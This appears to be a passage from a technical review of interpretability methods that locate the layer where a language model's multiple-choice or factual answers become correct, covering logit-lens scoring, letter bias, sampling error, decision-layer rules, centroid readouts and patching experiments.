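| 10 | 2.1 (2.0) | 1.0 (1.0) | 0.9 (1.0) | 0.7 (0.8) | "the" |
| 18 | 9.0 (8.9) | 7.5 (7.6) | 8.8 (7.9) | 7.4 (7.5) | A |
| 25 | 13.2 (13.0) | 11.9 (12.1) | 16.4 (12.5) | 11.8 (12.0) | C |

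For simplicity, calibration here means subtracting each letter's median and choosing the letter with the largest remainder.

At layer 10, all three rules give a wrong answer. The top token is "the", the leading letter is A, and A still leads by a meaningless 0.1 after each letter's usual score is subtracted. At layer 18, A is both the top token and the leading letter, so full-vocabulary and option-restricted scoring both mark the answer wrong. Only calibration gives the correct answer, C, because C's score is 0.9 above its usual level and A's is only 0.1 above. At layer 25, all three rules give C.

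The answer therefore first appears at layer 18 or layer 25, depending on the rule, and both results are correct. By layer 18, the hidden state already supports C more strongly for this question than for others, but a model that stopped there would output A.

### Scoring the text of an option

Cloze scoring needs the probability of a whole option text instead of a single letter. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a test of university-level mathematics, gives the standard formula for a model's output. Applied to layer $l$, with the question as $x$ and the option's tokens as $y_1, \dots, y_m$, it becomes

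$$\text{score}_l(y) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p_l(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}),$$

which researchers usually divide by the length $m$. The option with the highest score is the layer's answer.

The score of a multi-token answer is harder to interpret at an intermediate layer than at the output. Each token's score comes from the hidden state at the previous position, so the curve combines readouts from several positions. Later fragments of a word can also be easy to predict from its spelling. Once "bas" is in the text, a layer may give "alt" a high probability without using any information about Earth's core.

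### Letter bias

*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) traces letter bias to two sources. The larger is token bias, a preference for a particular letter itself. The other, position bias, is a preference for options in a particular place in the list, and it varies more between models and tasks.

The prompt can also introduce bias. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave survey questions to the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. When the instructions included a dummy example ending in "Answer: C", the top-scoring letter was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the instructions instead asked the model to start with a single letter.

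If A is the correct answer to 40 out of 100 questions, a layer that always favours A scores 40% and appears to carry information about the answers. A balanced answer key prevents this, but the bias can still hide useful information, as at layer 18 in the example.

Shuffling the options can solve this too. Researchers present each question four times, moving every option along by one place each time, so that "iron" appears once under each letter. They then add up the four logits for "iron" and do the same for the other options. If the bias adds a fixed amount to each letter's logit, every option's total includes the same bias, which cancels when the totals are compared. Position bias cancels with it, because the letters stay in order while the texts move. This takes four runs per question. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* describes a method called PriDe, which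 estimates the model's prior preference for each letter and removes it from the predictions, with little extra computation and no answer key.

### Several tokens for one letter

An intermediate layer may favour "b", "B)" or "second", so if the scoring counts only "B", the layer could hold the right answer and still score at chance. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal list this as a limitation of their curves. One remedy is to add up the probabilities of all tokens that stand for the same option. This is harder for option A, because "A" is also an English word. Cappelletti and colleagues point out that a reply may begin "A possible answer could be C". Counting "a" as a version of option A would bias the result towards A at layers where ordinary words are still the most probable tokens.

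Measured accuracy depends on how the space after "Answer:" is handled. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared two methods in 15 models. In the first, the prompt ends with the space and the scoring uses "B"; in the second, the prompt ends with the colon and the scoring uses " B", a single token that includes the space. The second method gave higher MMLU accuracy for every model, by 0.1 to 2.5 points, and the choice of method changed which model ranked first. The largest gain on any dataset was more than 11 points, for Qwen 2.5 72B on HellaSwag. In a study of layers, the choice also changes which hidden states produce the accuracy curve, because the final position is the space in the first method and the colon in the second.

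Software can also look up the wrong token. Some tokenisers split an option into a word-boundary marker and the option itself, so code that takes the first token gives every option the same score. Guo and colleagues found a related problem on Qwen3-4B. Adding a space before each of five rating options raised the option mass from about 0.00001 to 0.99, but only because all five options then began with the same space token. Researchers can rule this out by checking that the four letters have four different token IDs.

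### Sampling error and paired comparison

An accuracy measured on $N$ questions is an estimate. If the true accuracy is $a$, its standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{N}}.$$

With 100 questions, the standard error is 4.3 points at an accuracy of 25%, 5.0 points at 50% and 4.0 points at 80%. The 95% margin is about twice as large, so a difference of a few points between two layers means little. In the study by Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, for example, Mistral's accuracy on SuperGPQA rises from 27% to 33% at the layer they identify as decisive. This rise would be weak evidence by itself, although they located the layer by a different measure. Reducing the standard error to 1 point takes up to 2,500 questions. Halawi and colleagues sampled 1,000 prompts per model and dataset, and report standard errors of about 1.3 to 1.5 points for their averages.

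A smooth curve is no sign of precision. Every layer answers the same questions, so an unusually easy sample lifts the whole curve together. This also makes it possible to compare layers more precisely than the standard errors suggest, by counting the questions on which they differ. Let $b$ be the number that only the later layer gets right, and $c$ the number that only the earlier layer gets right. Then

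$$\text{difference} = \frac{b-c}{N}, \qquad \text{SE} \approx \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}.$$

Suppose accuracy rises from 56% to 62% between two layers on the same 100 questions. If the layers had answered separate samples of that size, the standard error of the difference would be 6.9 points, and the rise could easily be noise. If six answers changed from wrong to right and none changed the other way, the standard error is only 2.4 points. McNemar's test calculates how often a split at least this uneven would occur if changes in both directions were equally likely. All six changes would go in the same direction about 3% of the time. But the same rise could also come from 20 answers that improved and 14 that got worse, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 40% of the time. The accuracy curve is the same in both cases, so papers need to report both counts.

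*Mind the Gap* shows how much pairing can help. One Gemma model scored 57.43% with one treatment of the space and 57.77% with the other. If each score had come from a separate sample of about 14,000 questions, roughly the size of MMLU, the 0.34-point difference would be smaller than its standard error. But both scores came from the same questions, and the difference was significant under McNemar's test. The test accounts only for chance in which questions were chosen, so a different wording of the prompt could still change the result.

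### Letter scores and written answers

A model's written answer can differ from the highest-scoring letter at its last layer. Models trained to follow instructions may begin their reply with "Sure" or refuse to answer. Wang and colleagues compared the letter with the written answer for six such models, using a trained classifier to find the chosen option in each reply. On MMLU, the two differed on 51.4% of questions for the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, 13.2% for the 70-billion-parameter version and 9.0% for Mixtral. All six models were less accurate when scored by letter than by written answer. The model whose two answers differed most often scored 34.9% by letter and 41.0% by written answer.

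Two ways of reading a model's answers can give similar accuracies but different answers to many questions. A version of Mistral 7B scored 53.2% on its letter answers and 53.6% on its written answers, although the two differed on 10.2% of questions. Where they differ, the written answer is probably the better guide to the model's behaviour. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers changed less when researchers altered the prompt.

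Newer results suggest that the mismatch depends heavily on the model and the prompt. Cappelletti and colleagues raised the letter accuracy of Gemma-2-9B on MMLU from 33.9% to 72.1% by adding only an answer stem. Across eight models, the average gain over 14 benchmarks ranged from 1.8 to 25.9 points. With the stem, letter accuracy often equalled the accuracy of written answers, but Cappelletti and colleagues compared only the totals, not the answers to each question. Guo and colleagues compared individual answers for three Qwen3 models on 240 reading passages. The letter choice matched the written answer every time their software could identify a written answer.

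*BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared written answers with probability scoring, which appends each candidate answer to the prompt and picks the most probable. Probability scoring gave much lower accuracy on every multiple-choice benchmark tested. Part of the gap may arise because a model can reason in a written reply before it answers.

Before relying on a letter-based curve, researchers can have the model write answers to a sample of questions and count how often they match the top letter at the last layer. If the match is poor, the curve shows the build-up of answers that the model often would not give.

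Models that reason at length before answering complicate this check. They often state their answer in free text even on multiple-choice questions, and *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) found that their scores depend strongly on the rule used to extract it. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) let Qwen3-8B finish its reasoning and then read the letter probabilities in a separate step. By then the reasoning has often stated the answer, so a layer curve measured at that point may mostly show the model copying it. Measuring the curve before the reasoning shows the model's immediate guess, which may change as it reasons.

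## Finding the layer at which the answer becomes correct

An accuracy curve has a value for every layer, but researchers usually want a single layer, such as layer 18, at which the answer becomes correct. They find it by applying one of several rules to the curve, and different rules can give quite different layers for the same curve.

### Rules for turning a curve into a layer

Some rules need only the accuracy at each layer, $\text{acc}_l$. The steepest-step rule picks the layer with the largest rise over the layer before it:

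$$\arg\max_l\,(\text{acc}_l - \text{acc}_{l-1}).$$

The halfway rule picks the first layer at which accuracy has covered half the distance from the chance level $c$ to its peak:

$$\min\left\{l : \text{acc}_l \ge c + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\max_k \text{acc}_k - c\right)\right\}.$$

The threshold rule picks the first layer where accuracy exceeds a fixed level. Billa used 10% for the logit lens and 50% for a trained network, and also tried 90% of peak accuracy.

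The settling rule works on one question at a time and finds the layer after which the answer no longer changes. If $a_l(s)$ is the option that leads at layer $l$ on question $s$, and $L$ is the last layer, then

$$\text{settle}(s) = \min\{l : a_k(s) = a_L(s)\ \text{for every}\ k \ge l\}.$$

The idea comes from research on image classifiers. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, called this layer the prediction depth and used it to measure how difficult an example is for the network. The saturation layer described earlier is the equivalent for a language model's top token.

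Here is an invented curve for a 12-layer model that answers 100 four-option questions. The bottom row gives the share of answers that have settled by each layer.

| Layer | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 25% | 41% | 47% | 56% | 75% | 81% | 85% | 83% |
| Rise in points | 0 | 16 | 6 | 9 | 19 | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| Settled | 10% | 22% | 28% | 36% | 58% | 78% | 92% | 100% |

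With a threshold of 40%, the answer becomes correct at layer 6. Accuracy passes the halfway mark of 55% at layer 8, and its largest increase is from layer 8 to layer 9. It reaches 90% of its peak at layer 10 and its peak at layer 11. Half of the answers have settled by layer 9, but it takes until layer 11 for 90% to settle. The settling rule gives a separate layer for each of the 100 answers, so anyone using it also has to decide how to summarise them.

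Sampling error can shift these results by several layers. The rises into layers 6 and 9 differ by only 3 points, so a different sample of 100 questions could easily reverse their order and move the steepest step three layers earlier. The halfway and threshold rules return the first layer above the mark even if accuracy then falls back below it, so a brief early rise can make them pick too early a layer. Researchers can check for both problems by resampling the questions many times and recomputing the layer each time.

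The rules give nearly the same layer when the accuracy curve has one sharp rise. On Billa's arithmetic prompts, Gemma's accuracy is 0.4% at layer 20, 26.4% at layer 21, 54.5% at layer 22 and 68.6% at layer 23. A 10% threshold gives layer 21, the steepest-step and halfway rules give layer 22, and a threshold of 90% of the peak gives layer 23.

A looser version of the settling rule takes the first layer at which the answer matches the final one, even if it changes again later. *Depth Exploration for LLM Decoding* (2026), a paper about how many layers each generated token needs, defines both versions and uses the stricter one by default. *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement* (Kongmanee, 2025) tested GPT-2 on questions whose answer was in one of several documents in the prompt. When that document was in the middle of a long prompt, the correct token first ranked top at about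 the same layer as usual, but the model took many more layers to settle on it. The looser rule would give almost the same layer as usual in these cases, so it would miss most of the delay.

The settling rule always returns a layer, since the last layer's answer matches itself. Even an orderly pattern of settling proves little, because Lioubashevski and colleagues found that the four top-ranked tokens still tended to settle in order of rank in an untrained GPT-2 XL with random weights.

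A settled answer can also be wrong. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (Kim, Yoo and Oh, 2025) used the tuned lens to apply the settling rule to option letters in five models and 11 datasets. Right and wrong answers settled at similar layers, though wrong answers tended to settle a little later. The correlation between being wrong and settling late was positive in 81 of the 85 reported cases, but below 0.3 in 58 of them. The rise in an accuracy curve therefore mostly marks where the model's answer appears, right or wrong, and the curve's height depends on how often that answer is right.

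*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) defines a transition layer by a rule that does not consider correctness. On MMLU, it is the first layer at which the tuned lens's top four tokens are the four option letters. This layer matched the point where GPT2-XL, Pythia 6.9B and Llama2-7B moved from collecting the options to choosing among them. It came too late in Llama3-8B, where three of the letters were in the top four much earlier but the remaining one sometimes appeared there in lower case, which the rule did not accept.

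### A decision layer for multiple-choice questions

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal applied the steepest-step rule to the rank of the model's final answer instead of to accuracy. They tested four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on 100 questions from each of four datasets. The datasets were CommonsenseQA, SuperGPQA, QASC (whose questions require combining several facts) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU). Every question had four options.

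One paper used the logit lens to rank the four answer letters at each layer, then averaged the rank of the model's final choice across questions. The average is 2.5 if the ranking is random and 1 if the final choice always ranks first. The paper calls the layer where this average falls most steeply the hard decision layer.

The formula printed in the paper has the wrong sign. It maximises the rank at layer $l$ minus the rank at layer $l-1$, so anyone who implements it as printed would pick the layer where the final answer moves furthest down the ranking. The text describes the steepest drop in rank number, which is the largest move up the ranking. The reported ranks do fall at the chosen layers, so the mistake is probably confined to the formula.

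The table gives accuracy in per cent before the decision layer, at that layer and at the output.

| Model | Decision layer | QASC | MMLU-Pro | CommonsenseQA | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 28 → 59 → 74 | 25 → 45 → 59 | 24 → 63 → 80 | 29 → 41 → 32 (layer 23) |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 38 → 56 → 62 | 30 → 46 → 49 | 45 → 68 → 76 | 27 → 33 → 37 |
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 31 → 70 → 72 | 23 → 58 → 61 | 26 → 87 → 86 | 24 → 40 → 41 |
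| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 27 → 51 → 67 | 32 → 45 → 47 | 30 → 56 → 72 | 27 → 36 → 41 (layer 33) |

The paper's captions are inconsistent about the first two figures in each cell. One describes them as average accuracies, the first over all layers before the decision layer and the second over all layers from it onwards. Another, for a table that repeats some of the numbers, describes them as accuracies at the layer just before the decision layer and at the decision layer. The paper's discussion fits the single-layer description better. If the figures are averages, Llama's accuracy at layer 18 is probably lower than it appears in the table.

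Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal conclude that each model has a fixed decision layer. This holds in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, which is strong support given how different the datasets are. Both exceptions are on SuperGPQA, the hardest dataset. Llama's final accuracy there is 32%, which guessing could produce on 100 questions, so the rule was applied to answers that were little more than guesses.

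The evidence that models commit to an answer at this layer is much weaker, except for Qwen. Qwen's final letter has an average rank between 1.01 and 1.09 at layer 25, so it already ranks first on nearly every question. Llama's average at layer 18 is 1.97 on MMLU-Pro. Since a letter can rank no lower than fourth, an average of 1.97 over 100 questions means that the final letter did not yet rank first on at least 33 of them. Granite's average on the same dataset is 1.90, so its final letter did not yet rank first on at least 30 questions. The steepest-step rule cannot distinguish a commitment from a gradual change, because every rising curve has a steepest step.

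The paper also states that accuracy before the decision layer is close to the 25% chance level. Mistral is an exception on two datasets, at 45% and 38%. Its final letter also ranks better than random before layer 20 on all four datasets, with averages between 1.86 and 2.09. The pattern is similar for every model on SuperGPQA, where the final letter has an average rank of 2.1 to 2.2 before the decision layer although accuracy is near chance. A preference for particular letters could explain this. If a model favours B in its early layers and also ends up choosing B on questions it can't answer, the final letter will rank well early on.

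These results also weaken the suggestion that models could do without the layers after the decision layer. On all three datasets where Llama's decision layer is 18, cutting the model off there would lower its score by 14 to 17 points. Granite would lose 16 points on QASC and CommonsenseQA. Qwen would lose at most 3 points without its last 11 layers, so the proposal works for one of the four models, at least when the scoring considers only the option letters.

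Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal also trained Qwen and Llama further on 8,000 to 10,000 questions from each dataset. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The decision layer stayed the same in seven of eight cases. The exception was Llama on SuperGPQA, where it moved from layer 23 to layer 18, the same layer as on the other datasets.

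This training improved the two models at different layers. Llama's final accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 80% to 86%, but its accuracy at layer 18 fell from 63% to 60%. On MMLU-Pro, its final accuracy rose by 6 points and its accuracy at layer 18 fell by 5. The trained Llama gained 25 or 26 points between layer 18 and the output on both datasets, so removing the layers after 18 would do even more damage than before. Qwen's improvement was already visible at layer 25, where accuracy on QASC rose from 70% to 79%.

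The layer was the same for QASC questions with three, four or five options, at 25 for Qwen and 18 for Llama. Accuracy before that layer roughly followed the chance levels of 33%, 25% and 20%, and Llama gained another 15 or 16 points after it in each case. In a separate test, using other option labels did not change the layer either, although Roman numerals made the jump in accuracy less distinct.

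Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal infer that the decision layer is a property of the architecture and not a result of training, but their tests don't support such a strong conclusion. They trained with LoRA for only one pass over a few thousand questions, which is little compared with the model's original training. This can show only that light training doesn't change the decision layer. Separating the two explanations would require comparing models with the same architecture but different original training.

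In a brief test on written solutions to maths problems, Qwen's top token also tended to stabilise around layer 25, but the lower-ranked tokens followed no clear pattern.

### Answer centroids for open questions

Rana looked for the same kind of jump without option letters or the unembedding. The questions cover 2,256 facts from Wikidata, a public database, such as which sport an athlete plays. They have only 62 possible answers: 24 countries, 16 cities, 12 languages and 10 sports. Each answer therefore recurs often enough to have a meaningful average final-position state, which Rana calls its centroid:

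$$\mu_a = \frac{1}{|Q_a|}\sum_{q \in Q_a} h_q,$$

where $Q_a$ is the set of questions that the model answered with $a$, and $h_q$ is the state for question $q$ at the layer in question.

Rana computed the centroids from questions about half of the people, towns and other subjects, and used questions about the other half for testing. Rana's measure, readability, is the share of test questions whose state is closer to the centroid of the answer the model gave than to that of any other answer of the same kind. Before measuring distances, Rana rescaled the states so that a few very large dimensions would not dominate.

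Readability measures whether the state matches the model's own answer. If the model wrongly answers "Chile" and the state is closest to the centroid for Chile, the question counts as readable. When Rana built the centroids from the true answers instead, the closest centroid matched the true answer in 61% to 75% of cases late in the network. With the ordinary centroids, it matched the model's own answer in 86% to 94%.

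Rana found the onset layer with the halfway rule:

| Model | Onset layer | Depth | Readability one layer earlier | At onset | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 of 32 | 47% | 32% | 71% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 of 28 | 71% | 28% | 67% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 26 of 42 | 62% | 35% | 83% | 92% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 16 | 62% | 35% | 74% | 86% |

Readability roughly doubles within one layer in all four models. The depth at which this increase starts has no steady relation to model size, and is 62% in both the largest and smallest models. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal had suggested that the answer is determined earlier in larger models, but they based this on four models, each from a different developer.

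A first-crossing rule could have picked the wrong layer here. Rana gives readability before the jump as 20% to 55%, and the halfway mark is about 50%. At the upper end of that range, the rule would have returned a layer well before the jump if applied to the test questions. Rana avoided this by finding the onset on training questions, where the early values were evidently lower.

Several controls rule out simple explanations for the jump. A classifier given only the spelling of the question, without using a language model, reached 11% to 18%, so clues such as a Japanese-sounding name explain little of the jump. In Llama-3.1-8B, centroids built from one type of question, such as citizenship, also identified the answer in 91% of questions of other types, such as where a town is. Centroids built from plainly worded questions worked equally well on casual rewordings.

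Rana also stripped every state of the directions that the unembedding uses for the answer names. Readability in late layers stayed at 94%, so the centroids capture more than a word's output direction. They could still capture a plan to say that word, which the model may store along other directions. The rescaling did not create the jump either. In the original states, the questions' states moved toward their centroids most sharply at the onset, although they continued to move closer for about ten more layers.

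The jump was much smaller for sports (7 to 19 points) than for countries, cities and languages (41 to 52 points). Sports are the only answers in the set that are not names. The sports category also has the fewest possible answers and only one type of question, so it's unclear which of these differences explains the smaller jump.

#### Moving a state to another centroid

The fact that an answer is readable does not show that the model uses the information. Rana tested this on questions that the model had answered wrongly, 121 to 233 per model, by shifting the state at one layer from the wrong answer's centroid to the right one's:

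$$h' = h + (\mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{given}}).$$

The model then continued from the shifted state as usual. Shifts made before the onset layer corrected 0% to 1% of the wrong answers. After that layer, their success rate rose the later Rana applied them. At 90% of the model's depth, they corrected 97% of wrong answers in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma, 94% in Qwen and 83% in Llama-3.2-1B. Random shifts of the same length changed the reply in 14% to 34% of cases but gave the right answer in 2% to 4%.

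The early moves were small because centroids are closer together in early layers, but size alone does not explain why they failed. Rana repeated the test in Llama-3.2-1B with enlarged moves. At the onset layer, a move of 17% of the state's length corrected 36% of wrong answers. Before the onset, moves of that size corrected at most 2%, and moves of 44% of the state's length corrected at most 4%, the same as random moves. Rana suggests that attention brings the answer to the final position only at the onset and overwrites whatever was there before, but has not tested this.

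Success rates are high late in the network, but the moves there may simply write the new answer into the state, because at 90% of depth they are 42% to 49% of the state's length and close to the output. Comparing moves of similar size just before and just after the onset gives better evidence that the model uses the centroids. Full moves corrected 0% to 1% of wrong answers at the last depth tested before the onset, while half-length moves corrected 4% to 16% at the first depth tested at or after it. Moves therefore begin to work at the onset layer, but they work far better in later layers.

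#### Near misses

A wrong answer to an open question counted as a near miss if the model chose the right answer from four options in at least three of the four orders in which Rana presented them. Near misses made up 60% of wrong answers in Llama-3.1-8B, 54% in Qwen and 52% in Gemma. In Llama-3.2-1B they made up 6%, close to the 5% expected from random guessing.

In near misses, the right answer's centroid was typically the nearest or second-nearest to the state at the onset layer. For other wrong answers, its median rank was between 4 and 8. Given one near miss and one other wrong answer, this rank identified the near miss 75% to 82% of the time. The right answer's rank in the model's final output did about equally well (77% to 82%), so the onset layer adds little when the output probabilities are available. The model's confidence in its reply did worse (49% to 66%).

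### Why Llama-3.1-8B gets layers from 15 to 32

Four studies, including the three already described, report the layer at which answers become correct in Llama-3.1-8B or the closely related Llama-3-8B, both of which have 32 layers. The fourth, *All for One* (2025), studies mental arithmetic and reports that high accuracy emerges around layer 24 in Llama-3-8B, with similar results for Llama-3.1-8B. It counts an answer as correct if it is among the logit lens's top three tokens.

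| Study | Questions | Readout and scoring | Rule | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rana | Open factual questions | Nearest centroid, scored against the model's own answer | Halfway to peak | 15 |
| Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal | Four options, answered by letter | Logit lens, option letters only | Steepest step | 18 (23 on SuperGPQA) |
| *All for One* | Arithmetic | Logit lens, top three tokens | Visible rise | About 24 |
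| Billa | Short prompts to complete | Logit lens, full vocabulary | Peak | 26 to 32 |

Billa counts layers from 0, which puts these peaks at layer 25 for geography, 29 for arithmetic and analogies, and 31 for sequences and word changes such as plurals. The table counts from 1, so Billa's layer 31 is layer 32 there, the output layer. This difference of one is small here, but it would matter to anyone who copied a layer number from one study into the code of another.

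The rule explains part of the spread, because a peak normally comes later than the main rise. Llama's letter accuracy on CommonsenseQA is 63% at layer 18 and 80% at the output, so its peak must also come after layer 18. But Billa's curves stay at zero for the first 70% to 80% of the network, so even a rule based on the first rise would give a layer in the twenties.

Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the readout and the scoring. Rana's country questions and Billa's geography prompts both ask for simple facts, but the centroids identify most answers by layer 15, while the logit lens finds none until at least layer 22. Like a probe, a centroid can pick up information that the logit lens misses. Full-vocabulary scoring also requires the correct token to outscore more than 128,000 others. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal also used the logit lens, but the correct letter had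 to outscore only three others.

Other studies also suggest that answers appear late when hidden states are projected onto the vocabulary. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (*Answer, Assemble, Ace*, 2024) found that the state at layer 24 of Olmo 7B Instruct already determined which letter the model would choose, but that letter's logit-lens score rose most at layers 26 and 29. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) reports that the logits of the candidate answers in Llama 3.1 8B barely changed over the first 15 layers, then rose slowly until layer 20. The last layer alone contributed about half of their final value. The prompts in that study set a known fact against a false statement, which may have affected when the logits rose.

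The layer at which the answer becomes correct also depends on the task. To answer a multiple-choice question by letter, the model must link its chosen option to a label, a step that an open question doesn't require. Even with the same readout, scoring and rule for choosing the layer, accuracy on Billa's five kinds of prompt peaks at layers up to six apart.

Free text may have no single onset layer. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) measured the layer at which each generated token settled in six models. The share of tokens that settled in the last quarter of the layers ranged from 33% in Llama-3.1-8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B. Llama's low share may partly reflect repetitive output. One of its runs of 2,048 tokens used only 45 different tokens, and a model can probably predict the next token of a repeating phrase at an early layer.

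The models also differ slightly, since Rana and Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal used the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, while Billa appears to have used the base version. The gap between methods also varies by model. In Qwen2.5-7B, the centroid onset is layer 20 of 28 and Billa's peaks are at the 26th and 27th layers, a gap of 6 or 7 layers, compared with 11 to 17 in Llama. Subtracting a fixed number of layers therefore won't convert one kind of result into the other.

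Billa also tested the effect of changing only the readout, but on Gemma-2-2B. Replacing the logit lens with the tuned lens moved the peak by two or three layers when the prompts and peak rule stayed the same. None of the four studies compared centroids with a lens, or open questions with lettered ones, on the same facts, so it is unknown how much of the spread in the Llama results each difference explains. Rana's questions would suit a comparison of question formats because they exist in both open and multiple-choice form, although Rana used the multiple-choice versions only to identify near misses.

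## When early layers show the answer format and not the knowledge

After "Answer:", a model has to predict both that an option letter comes next and which letter it is. A list labelled A to D followed by "Answer:" is enough to predict that a letter comes next, even for a reader who can't understand the question. A hidden state can therefore favour letters over other tokens without favouring the right letter, and accuracy can rise across layers because the model has picked up the answer format.

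Two margins keep the format and the choice apart. With $z_{l,s}(v)$ for the logit of token $v$ at layer $l$ on question $s$, $O$ for the option letters and $t(s)$ for the correct one,

$$\text{format}_l(s) = \max_{v \in O} z_{l,s}(v) - \max_{v \notin O} z_{l,s}(v), \qquad \text{choice}_l(s) = z_{l,s}(t(s)) - \max_{v \in O,\, v \ne t(s)} z_{l,s}(v).$$

Full-vocabulary scoring counts an answer as correct only if the choice margin and the format margin are both positive, while option-restricted scoring requires only a positive choice margin. Full-vocabulary accuracy can therefore jump at a layer where only the format margin has changed.

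### Frequent words, then options, then a choice

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens to follow the top-ranked token through the layers of GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. They first prompted the models with Wikipedia passages cut off at random points, and sorted each model's vocabulary by how often its tokens occur in Wikipedia. The ten most frequent tokens make up about a quarter of the text. In Pythia's first layer, one of these ten ranked first on more than 75% of prompts, compared with about a third at the output. Later layers replaced about 80% of these early predictions. When the first layer's top token was outside the 100 most frequent, later layers replaced it almost every time.

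Gupta and colleagues describe the early predictions as statistical guesses. Without much context, a common word is the guess most likely to be right. The 75% figure reflects only which token ranks first, not how probable that token is. If a layer's readout gave "the" a probability of 5% on every prompt and every other token less, "the" would rank first every time. One would expect the 75% figure from states that hardly distinguish one prompt from another.

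The multiple-choice experiments used MMLU and three classification tasks, including the sentiment of film reviews. Each prompt contained four solved examples before the question. At each layer, Gupta and colleagues computed the average rank of each valid answer (the four letters for MMLU, "positive" and "negative" for sentiment). The valid answers reached the top ranks in roughly the first half of the network, and their order changed in later layers. In Pythia, the top-ranked letter on MMLU kept changing, with some bias towards A in the middle layers. On sentiment, "positive" ranked above "negative" on average until the last layer. GPT2-XL, the smallest of the four models, had extreme biases of this kind.

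If a middle layer ranks the four answer letters above all other tokens but usually puts A first, its output reflects the answer format but contains little information about which answer is correct. When accuracy is measured over the full vocabulary, any rise up to that layer would mostly reflect the letters moving to the top of the ranking.

The solved examples probably help a letter rank first at an earlier layer, since the prompt already contains four answers in the right format. Without examples, a letter may rank first only at a much later layer, or not at all. Some of the models that Cappelletti and colleagues tested rarely ranked a letter first even at the output.

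### The patching test

Gupta and colleagues checked the two phases without a lens by using activation patching, which replaces a hidden state in one run with the state from another. They took the state at the final position of a sentiment prompt after a given layer and put it in the same place in a run on an MMLU question. They then recorded whether the model produced a letter, a sentiment label or something else.

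The patch changes only one position, so attention blocks in the remaining layers can still read the MMLU prompt from the others. After a patch in an early layer, Pythia still answered with a letter, so the later layers must have recovered the format from the prompt. After a patch in a late layer, it answered an MMLU question with "positive" or "negative". By then the state at the final position determined which set of labels the answer would come from. The other models gave similar results.

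The switch happened close to the transition layer from the previous section, except in Llama3-8B. For sentiment prompts, the transition layer is the first layer where the top two tokens are "positive" and "negative", but in Llama3-8B "neutral" stayed in the top two. In a printed example, "negative" did not replace it in second place until layer 29 (counting from 0). The state had pointed to a sentiment label long before then, but the definition requires both "positive" and "negative" in the top two.

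This is good evidence about when the set of labels becomes fixed, but it doesn't show when the model chooses among them. The test accepts either "positive" or "negative", so a patched state that produced "positive" for every review would pass. To find out when the choice becomes fixed, a researcher would have to patch between two MMLU questions with different correct letters and see which letter the model outputs.

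### How much depends on the lens

Under the plain logit lens, most of the top tokens in early layers instead come from outside the 1,000 most frequent. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens, which often fails to decode early states. Tens of thousands of tokens fall outside the top 1,000, so a nonsense readout would usually be one of them. The researchers then tested whether the tuned lens had created the opposite pattern, with frequent tokens in the early layers.

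One test compared each token's average probability under the tuned lens with its average probability at the output. The two matched closely even in early layers, so the lens does not give frequent tokens too much probability. But the test does not show whether the frequent tokens come from the model's hidden state or from the lens itself. The lens is trained to match the output, and its learned constant vector could reproduce the average output distribution from a state that contained no information about the prompt.

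They also retrained the lens for Pythia with the weight of "the" in the training loss cut by a factor of 1,000, which gave it about as much influence as a much rarer token. "The" was still the second most common top token in the early layers. This is stronger evidence that the states themselves favour "the", but the test changed the weight of only one token, and a constant that favours "of" and "and" may well favour "the" too.

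Gupta and colleagues also argue that a fault in the lens would appear at every layer, because every layer's lens is trained with the same objective. But such a fault could fade with depth, since a lens relies less on its constant term when the hidden state contains more information. A more direct check would be to feed each layer's lens the average hidden state and see which tokens it returns.

Whether the answer format or the correct choice appears first also depends on the readout. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) gave models eight labelled examples of a text-classification task and then a new text. They projected intermediate states directly onto the unembedding and measured margins much like the two above. The correct label on average scored higher than the wrong ones after only a few layers, but the labels as a group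 scored far below other tokens until much later. By this measure, the choice begins before the format appears, the reverse of what Gupta and colleagues found.

The two results may be compatible. Direct projection tends to rank odd tokens first in early layers, so the labels can hardly rank first there, whatever the state contains. An enthusiastic review could also make "Positive" more likely from the start because of the word's meaning, whereas nothing in a question about Earth's core is related to the letter B. An average margin just above zero may also reflect a slight lean that gets few questions right.

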